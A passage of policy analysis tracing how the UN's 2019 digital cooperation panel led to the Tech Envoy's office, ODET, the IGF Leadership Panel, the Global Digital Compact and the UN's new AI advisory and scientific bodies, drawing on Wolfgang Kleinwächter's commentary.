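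An Options Paper of the previous summer had treated overlap as an advantage. Germany, the United Arab Emirates and the office of Guterres's special adviser had prepared it as a follow-up to the Panel. The UN dates it to August 2020, Kleinwächter to September. APC's *Civil Society Stakeholders’ Position Paper* (2022) quotes its suggestion of a "personal and institutional overlap" between the Envoy and the IGF, which might raise governments' interest in the forum. Having the same person in both places could well do that, but it would not settle which office was responsible for the work.

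### The Envoy's false start

The experts had asked for an open and transparent appointment. On 22 January 2021, three days after they met, Guterres named Fabrizio Hochschild, a Chilean UN official, as Envoy on Technology. As special adviser, Hochschild had coordinated the follow-up to the Panel, and his office had helped to write the Options Paper. He was to lead the Roadmap's implementation, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*.

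Hochschild was in the post for less than a week. On 27 January the UN told him it would place him on administrative leave while its internal investigators looked into formal complaints, Michelle Nichols of Reuters reported. Hochschild denied any wrongdoing, and the UN's spokesman said Guterres had not known of the accusations when he made the appointment, according to PassBlue's *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be* (2021). Guterres dismissed him after a yearlong investigation into allegations of sexual harassment, according to Edith Lederer's *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims* for the Associated Press. The UN did not give its reasons, saying the process was confidential.

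Maria Francesca Spatolisano ran the office as officer-in-charge. Her staff kept the round tables going and, with the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, surveyed the UN's own digital projects. More than 40 UN entities submitted over 500 entries. The Envoy was supposed to coordinate work on this scale without authority over the entities doing it.

The UN advertised the post and took applications until 27 January 2022. On that day 90 civil society groups wrote to Guterres asking for a longer deadline and a more open process. They wanted him to publish the applicants' names, the shortlist and a timetable, and to have shortlisted candidates declare that they had no commercial conflicts of interest. The groups attached a position paper from November 2020, which called for an Envoy who understood human rights and how the internet works, and had experience in multistakeholder policymaking.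 They also hoped the Envoy would monitor the UN's partnerships with technology companies, which Guterres had not mentioned as a task in the Roadmap. A few days later Global Partners Digital (2022), a human rights group, complained that the call for applications had come during the holidays and passed on a rumour that one front-runner had never heard of the call.

Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, as Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). Gill started work on 18 July, according to Swissinfo. He had run the Panel's secretariat with Jovan Kurbalija in 2018–2019, so he already knew the proposals well. Before Gill started, the post that Kleinwächter had called the "critical manager" of the whole process had gone almost 18 months without an appointed Envoy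 at work, nearly all of that time within the Roadmap's first two years.

In December 2024 the General Assembly decided to turn the Envoy's office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which opened on 1 January 2025. The United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) lists its five tasks. Its duties to advise the UN's leaders and to act as "advocate and focal point" repeat the Roadmap almost word for word. The others include coordination across the UN and follow-up to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that member states adopted in September 2024. The important change was in the office's standing, since governments established ODET, while Guterres had created the Envoy's office on his own initiative.

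The worry about New York and Geneva also came back. ODET has its headquarters in New York and only a small presence in Geneva. A critic in the Tech Policy Press article *Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN* thought New York was unwelcoming to the multistakeholder community, asked why the money was not going to the IGF, and called ODET an office "that no one really wants or needs". That description is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's decision to set up the office.

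### A commitment without the other signatories

The Panel's Global Commitment fared worse. Kleinwächter had hoped states and non-state actors would make a commitment by 24 October 2020, the UN's 75th anniversary. Governments did adopt an anniversary declaration that September. They promised to "improve digital cooperation", warned that people could misuse digital technologies to divide societies and undermine human rights, and said the UN "can provide a platform for all stakeholders".

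More than 1.4 million people gave their views during the preparations, but only member states adopted the text. Its one paragraph on digital matters contains no commitments by companies or anyone else outside government. Kleinwächter quoted the paragraph with approval in March 2021 and did not compare it with what he had hoped for.

Guterres also wanted a separate statement on digital trust and security. In his June article Kleinwächter wrote that companies and civil society should sign it alongside governments. Under Guterres's more modest proposal, member states would adopt the statement, which "could also be open to endorsement" by others afterwards, when they could no longer negotiate the text. More than 70 civil society organisations, technical experts and other prominent people wrote in support of the idea. UN officials were still exploring it in April 2021 but did not mention it in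 the July 2022 update.

### The Leadership Panel and the permanent IGF

The high-level body was created as the IGF Leadership Panel. In August 2022, Guterres appointed ten members for two years, among them Vint Cerf, the former Estonian president Toomas Hendrik Ilves and the journalist Maria Ressa. Five more people belong to it by virtue of their office: representatives of three host countries, the chair of the advisory group and the Technology Envoy (Global Issues, *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, 2022). The panel's size and the two ex officio seats are close to what the experts had suggested in January 2021, though their suggestion may not have been the reason.

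The Leadership Panel's role shrank between the Roadmap and the July 2022 update. In the Roadmap, the body was to coordinate follow-up and relay recommendations to decision-makers. In the update, UN officials wrote that it would "highlight" the IGF's discussions and possible follow-up, and help to spread them more widely. Kleinwächter still expected more of it. In *Internet Governance Forum*, a German report written while both the Panel and the Envoy's post were vacant, Kleinwächter (2022) described the Panel as a kind of bridge between the IGF and the UN's negotiating bodies.

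After almost a year of work, the Leadership Panel's members were still asking for the output they were supposed to pass on. Cerf (2023) said in *Opening statement at IGF Leadership Panel press conference* that the IGF should "evolve to become more output oriented". The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that analyses internet policy, saw the panel as an attempt to gain influence by having "some big-name people" speak for the forum, and thought the main result was more hierarchy.

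The IGF itself did much better in the 20-year review of WSIS. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, adopted on 17 December 2025, governments made the forum permanent, where previously it had depended on mandates that expired. They also promised its secretariat "appropriate staffing and resources" under UN budgetary procedures and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly's current session. This went further than the fundraising strategy of 2020, although the promised resources still have to be budgeted.

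Governments also asked the IGF to report its results to relevant UN bodies, and called on those bodies to take the results "into account in their work". This is the closest equivalent so far to the landing place of 2021. The bodies they named include the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which reviews progress on the WSIS goals, and the UN Group on the Information Society, which brings UN agencies together. Neither negotiates rules on cyberweapons or digital trade. The call covers "all relevant" UN entities, so it could include others, but none of them has to explain what it did with the IGF's advice.

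In the same resolution, governments noted that ODET would facilitate coordination across the UN on digital cooperation. They also called for a stronger Group on the Information Society, with a secretariat provided by the ITU in Geneva, as the UN's mechanism for coordinating programmes "on digital matters". Giving both bodies a coordinating role could create the duplication that the experts had worried about in 2021.

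### What Kleinwächter has said since

Kleinwächter has mostly seen these changes as progress. His *Internet Governance Outlook 2023* (CircleID, 2023) includes the new Envoy and the Leadership Panel among the good news of 2022. In January 2026 he called the WSIS review a success that had "lit some candles of hope".

In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*, he also described the work that remained. The advisory group and the Leadership Panel both needed new members, Guterres had to propose funding by August, and the forum needed a ten-year strategy. Kleinwächter saw the upcoming review of the Global Digital Compact as a chance for ODET and the other UN offices in New York and Geneva to show that they could work "hand in hand". He wrote "Let's wait and see" about how the Group on the Information Society would help with this.

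Kleinwächter seems to have become more careful about an intergovernmental track within the IGF. In the Outlook for 2021, he praised such a track as part of a stronger IGF. Five years later, he described how some states had tried to create an independent governmental track within the forum during the WSIS review, and he treated their failure as the defeat of another attempt to bring the internet's core resources under government control. The two positions are compatible if he objected only to the track's independence. In the end, governments asked the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", without specifying how much the other stakeholders would contribute.

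## Did these proposals lead to the UN's work on AI?

The proposals led to part of the UN's work on AI. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked in 2023 and 2024, came directly from the Roadmap. Two bodies that governments set up in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, have a less direct connection to the Roadmap and only a weak one to the 2019 Panel. Kleinwächter has commented on most of the steps between the proposals and these bodies, but he has not connected them himself.

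### From one recommendation to an advisory body

The High-Level Panel's recommendation on AI, reproduced in the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), concerned "autonomous intelligent systems". The Panel said that people should be able to explain these systems' decisions and remain accountable for their use, and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. It called for audits and certification schemes to check whether the systems met engineering and ethical standards, which governments and other stakeholders would develop. It also wanted more cooperation on applying principles such as transparency and freedom from bias, but did not propose a UN body to organise this in the recommendation.

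The recommendation drew hundreds of responses. In the Roadmap, Guterres named three remaining problems. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums on AI. More than 160 sets of AI principles existed, but no common platform brought them together. Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee the technology. He therefore planned an advisory body of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would advise him and the international community, share good practice and exchange views on standards and compliance.

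The advisory body was thus Guterres's own addition. He kept the Panel's preference for broad participation but reduced the audits and certification schemes to a topic for discussion. He agreed with the Panel about life-and-death decisions, since he was already calling for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But he noted that states were already handling the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

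More than three years went by before the advisory body existed. According to the ITU, the Envoy's office was coordinating the plan, and for much of that time the office had no Envoy. In 2023 Guterres proposed the body again. He now wanted it to meet regularly, review AI governance worldwide and recommend ways to align that governance with human rights and the common good. He promised to start work by the end of the year and said the options "could include an AI Accord", as Macau Business reported in *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*.

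Guterres set up the UN's AI Advisory Body that October. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report, traces its origin to the Roadmap. Guterres had planned seats for governments and companies, but the members served in a personal capacity, as the members of the 2018 Panel had.

The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries, who held 18 detailed discussions on particular issues and more than 50 consultation sessions, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. In their final report, published on 19 September 2024, they recommended measures including an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI.

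### The Global Digital Compact and the two new bodies

By then governments had almost finished the Global Digital Compact, which had a separate history. Guterres proposed it in September 2021 in "Our Common Agenda", his programme for renewing the UN. Two months later he told the Web Summit in Lisbon that the Roadmap "now has a destination". In the UN's 2023 policy brief *A Global Digital Compact*, he also linked the proposal to the UN's 2020 anniversary declaration. The Panel had wanted its Global Commitment in time for that anniversary, so this link also connects the Compact to the Panel.

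AI was one of several subjects in the brief. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact* lists the aims for AI, including transparency, safety and human control, and a framework combining existing norms, regulations and standards. Guterres also proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact. Jovan Kurbalija had suggested that name in 2019 for an expanded IGF, but Guterres meant a new body. Kleinwächter wrote in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2024* (2024) that the proposal was broadly rejected, including at the IGF in Kyoto. He preferred that the IGF oversee the Compact and report to the General Assembly every year.

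Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, and member states adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In it, they recognised the IGF as "the primary multistakeholder platform" for discussing internet governance. For AI, however, they committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue within the UN.

This matches what the Advisory Body recommended, but negotiators almost certainly did not copy it from the final report, which came out only days before they adopted the Compact. The interim report had been available since December 2023, but it did not propose an institutional model, although the Advisory Body's members had looked at more than twenty. The Compact and the Advisory Body's report were written over the same period, and the Envoy's office was involved with both.

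The General Assembly set the terms for the two bodies in August 2025. The Scientific Panel has seats for 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue is a meeting where governments and other stakeholders discuss how to govern AI. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military uses of AI.

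Guterres chaired an opening meeting for the Dialogue in New York in September 2025 and called for nominations to the Scientific Panel. Applications closed on 31 October. In January 2026 Kleinwächter reported on CircleID that the panel was behind schedule because Guterres had not yet chosen its members. The first full Dialogue was due in Geneva that July, together with the ITU's AI for Good summit and in parallel with the annual WSIS Forum.

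### When Kleinwächter turned to AI

In 2018 Kleinwächter treated AI as one of several new challenges. In his June 2019 article on the Panel's report, he mentioned it as the subject of negotiations that had little contact with others. He gave it more weight in January 2020, when he wrote on CircleID that one of the worst cases for the coming decade was an AI "which goes out of human control". He also thought AI could become a field for global cooperation because it was a problem for the whole world. He cited the International Space Station as an example of rivals working together, though he admitted that space was becoming a place of confrontation again.

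Five months later, his CircleID article on the Roadmap mentioned the planned advisory body in part of one sentence, as one of several new working groups. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2022* does not mention the body. There he discussed AI mainly in connection with weapons and human rights, and called UNESCO's new recommendation on the ethics of AI a milestone, partly because China and Russia had supported it. In January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he was still writing about AI mostly in terms of weapons and regulation. He feared that the war in Ukraine would supply the data for the next generation of autonomous weapons, and that the data would get better the longer the war lasted.

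The Outlook for 2024 has a long section on AI. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, Kleinwächter called AI "the top issue". By January 2026 it was one of five "baskets" into which he sorted internet governance. In 2022 he had used four, none of them for AI. He noticed early that the technology mattered but was late to pay attention to the UN's plans for it.

Kleinwächter connects some of the documents. In June 2020 he described the Panel's report as the starting point for the Roadmap. In January 2022 he quoted Guterres's remark about the Roadmap's destination, and a year later he wrote on CircleID that the Compact had given the Roadmap "a concrete project and a landing place". In 2024 he traced the Compact to the anniversary declaration and saw the Compact as a chance to carry out the Panel's proposal for IGF Plus.

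The AI bodies are missing from this account. His Outlook for 2024 covers the Advisory Body and the Compact in different sections and doesn't mention that the idea for the body came from the Roadmap. His Outlook for 2026 covers the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue but mentions neither the Roadmap nor the 2019 Panel. DENIC's *Quarterly report 03/2024* (2024), part of a series he writes for the .de domain registry, also lists the Compact and the Advisory Body's final report as separate topics. The link between the Panel and the UN's AI bodies is therefore an inference from the UN documents. Kleinwächter seems to have looked for the Panel's legacy mainly in the IGF.

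### How much continuity is there?

The best evidence for continuity is that some of the same people were involved throughout. Guterres convened the Panel, wrote the Roadmap, proposed the Compact, created the Advisory Body and was to choose the candidates for the Scientific Panel. Gill went from the Panel's secretariat to the Envoy's office. On the website of ODET, which succeeded that office, the page for the United Nations' *Launch of the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* has a menu linking to the Compact, the Advisory Body, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The menu may show who is responsible for these initiatives now, but it doesn't establish whether one of them led to another.

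The wording is also similar. The Panel supported an approach to cooperation that was "adaptive, agile, inclusive". In its interim report, the Advisory Body wanted AI governance "rooted in adaptive multistakeholder collaboration", and Kleinwächter remarked that its principles looked a little like "Internet Governance 2.0". This similarity is weak evidence, since much of the UN's writing on technology uses such language. The working method is stronger evidence, because each time the UN brought people together and collected advice, while governments kept the binding decisions for themselves.

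The Scientific Panel's main job is to assess research, and neither the High-Level Panel's recommendation on AI nor Guterres's 2020 plan included anything similar. It more closely resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed the IPCC as a model for AI at the 2023 G20 summit. The new bodies also draw their authority from member states, which negotiated their terms, whereas Guterres could create their predecessor, the Advisory Body, himself.

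The timing also suggests that the Roadmap was not the main cause. The UN made little use of the plan for an advisory body for three years, then took it up in 2023, when the G7 began its Hiroshima process on AI, Britain held its first AI summit and Joe Biden signed an executive order on the subject. The UN would probably have set up some kind of AI body that year even if Guterres had never written about one in 2020, though the Roadmap gave his officials a ready-made plan.

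This is close to what Kleinwächter hoped for in 2019, when he read the Panel's report as an agenda that could wait for better times. But times did not improve as he expected. The rivalry between the United States and China had worsened, and governments acted because they were worried about AI and wanted a share of its benefits.

The Panel's plainest statement on AI was that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, but this issue falls outside the remit of both new bodies. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons elsewhere for more than ten years. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that invited them to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Six voted against, including the United States and Russia. Kleinwächter thought the resolution vague, and it did not commit anyone to start negotiating a treaty.

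### Would something like ICANN suit AI?

In January 2024, Kleinwächter asked whether these proposals had led to the UN's work on AI. He noted that the internet's institutions of the 1990s had been non-governmental, while politicians now mostly proposed intergovernmental organisations for AI. Guterres had told the Security Council that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, could be a model for such an organisation. Kleinwächter thought it would be "a real step forward" if the debate on AI led to the next innovation in policymaking, and suggested the multistakeholder management of the internet as an inspiration.

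However, ICANN is a poor model for most of AI governance. Its influence rests on the root zone, the central list of top-level domains, and AI has no equivalent. A company can train and sell a model without asking any global coordinator. ICANN also does not decide what people may do with their websites.

Kleinwächter's distinction between governance "of" the internet and governance "on" it helps to explain this. Governance "of" the internet concerns shared technical resources, which he thinks the technical community has managed well. Governance "on" the internet concerns what people do with those resources, and in 2023 he wrote that no one size fits all there. Surveillance, disinformation and autonomous weapons belong to this second kind. An ICANN for AI might coordinate something narrow, such as a common format for reporting accidents, but it would not settle the hardest disputes.

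The IAEA comparison has its own problem, which Kleinwächter pointed out in 2022 when writing about arms control. Inspectors can count tanks and missiles, he wrote, "but how do you count bits and bytes?" Large data centres and advanced chips are easier to count than lines of code, so inspection may be possible, but it would need a treaty, and the countries with the most chips would have to let inspectors in.

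He also argued in 2024 that the Tunis definition of internet governance already covered AI and that newer terms such as "AI governance" and "data governance" had caused "more confusion than clarity". The definition is broad, but it covers only the internet. If a hospital's AI diagnostic system misses tuberculosis in some groups of patients, that is a problem of AI governance whether or not the system is online. Governments evidently saw a difference, since they confirmed the IGF's role in internet governance but placed the new AI bodies outside the IGF.

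### More forums for a crowded field

Kleinwächter proposed "creative networking" between existing bodies as a remedy for disconnected negotiations. AI has made such networking both more necessary and harder. For 2025 alone, he listed a summit in Paris, a G7 review, the ITU's summit, a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, UN consultations on autonomous weapons and several meetings of a commission on military AI. The UN was still working out the rules for its own AI panel and dialogue.

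Kleinwächter had written in the same article that the WSIS review needed no new institutions, and that work on "enhanced cooperation" should not end in new intergovernmental bodies. He did not apply this view to the two new AI bodies, which he described in 2026 without objecting to their creation. He may have thought that AI needed them, but he did not explain why the case was different.

The Scientific Panel could give trade negotiators, human rights lawyers and education ministries the same assessment of what AI systems can do, without requiring any of them to give up power. This kind of networking might work better than liaisons between committees, but much depends on whether the other forums read the panel's reports, which they are not obliged to do.

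The Dialogue is harder to defend on these grounds. It could become the common platform that Guterres found missing in 2020, and holding it alongside two established meetings in Geneva saves delegates a journey. But the three meetings could still reach separate conclusions, even if the same people attend them all in one week. The General Assembly also called for a three-day exchange on military AI, open to all stakeholders, in Geneva in the summer of 2026, so the UN had divided the subject before the first full Dialogue met.

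Participation by those outside government is another weak point. Kleinwächter complained that stakeholders had two minutes each to speak in the consultations on the Compact, and that no procedure determined what happened to their suggestions in the final negotiations. He recommended the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which a conference produced in April 2024, too late for the Compact. The Dialogue will have the same problem if companies and civil society groups can speak there but nobody has to answer them.

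### A smaller or a stronger UN

The United States wants the UN to do much less. Michael Kratsios, an adviser to Donald Trump, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI. His statement makes more sense as a warning about what might follow than as a description of a panel that summarises research and a meeting that cannot make rules. A body that begins by describing risks may later recommend limits on them. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view of American interests. In a report that Kleinwächter quotes, it called the belief that the United States need not lead on rules if it leads on innovation "a profound misreading of how power works".

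Others want more than the new bodies can provide. Speaking for African states in the Security Council in December 2024, Algeria called for a binding framework against the misuse of military AI and a mechanism in which developing countries would be "equal architects". China said at the same meeting that a few countries should not impose their rules on everyone else. China supports the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue, but it has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. Kleinwächter noted that China had left open whether this would be an international organisation or a non-governmental one controlled by the party leadership.

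In an essay published shortly before his death in 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, urged Washington and Beijing to negotiate directly on military AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done on nuclear arms. Two governments can bargain more easily than the UN's 193 member states, but an agreement between them would not address the absence of developing countries from international discussions of AI, which Guterres had described in the Roadmap.

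Kleinwächter reported in January 2026 that most UN members, including the EU countries, supported the two new bodies. Microsoft, Google and Meta had also expressed interest, although the US government opposed the bodies. The companies' interest is a practical argument for his multistakeholder model. An American boycott of a purely intergovernmental forum would also remove much of the expertise on the most advanced AI systems, whereas the companies that build those systems could still take part in the Dialogue.
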